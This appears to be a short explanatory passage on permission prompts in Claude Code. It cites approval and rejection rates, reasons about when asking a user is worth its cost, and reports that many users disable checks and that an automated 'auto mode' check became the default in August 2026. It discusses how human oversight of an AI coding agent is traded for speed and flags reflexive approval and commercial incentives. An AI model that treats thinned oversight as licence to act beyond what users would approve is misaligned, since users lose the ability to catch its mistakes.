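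According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. If we take 3% and 39% as the chances that the user objects, a question about a single action is worth asking only when a mistake would waste more than about 33 times as much as the question does. For a plan, the figure is about 2.6 times. The first calculation probably makes questions about single actions look less useful than they are, because Anthropic thinks many people approve them by reflex, and those people might have refused some of the actions if they had read the requests.

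Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or told the program not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of sessions began with the checks off. It also reports that business customers using the newer "auto mode", in which an automated check replaces most of the permission questions, completed about 25% more sets of code changes. Those customers chose the mode, so they may have been more productive anyway, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in people letting its agents run for longer.

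In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and small-team plans. People who had set a different default might be asked once whether to switch, while everyone else got a notice and was switched automatically. A user who turns off the permission questions after hundreds of sessions has given the program standing permission, while one who was switched by default has only not objected. Either can turn the questions back on.
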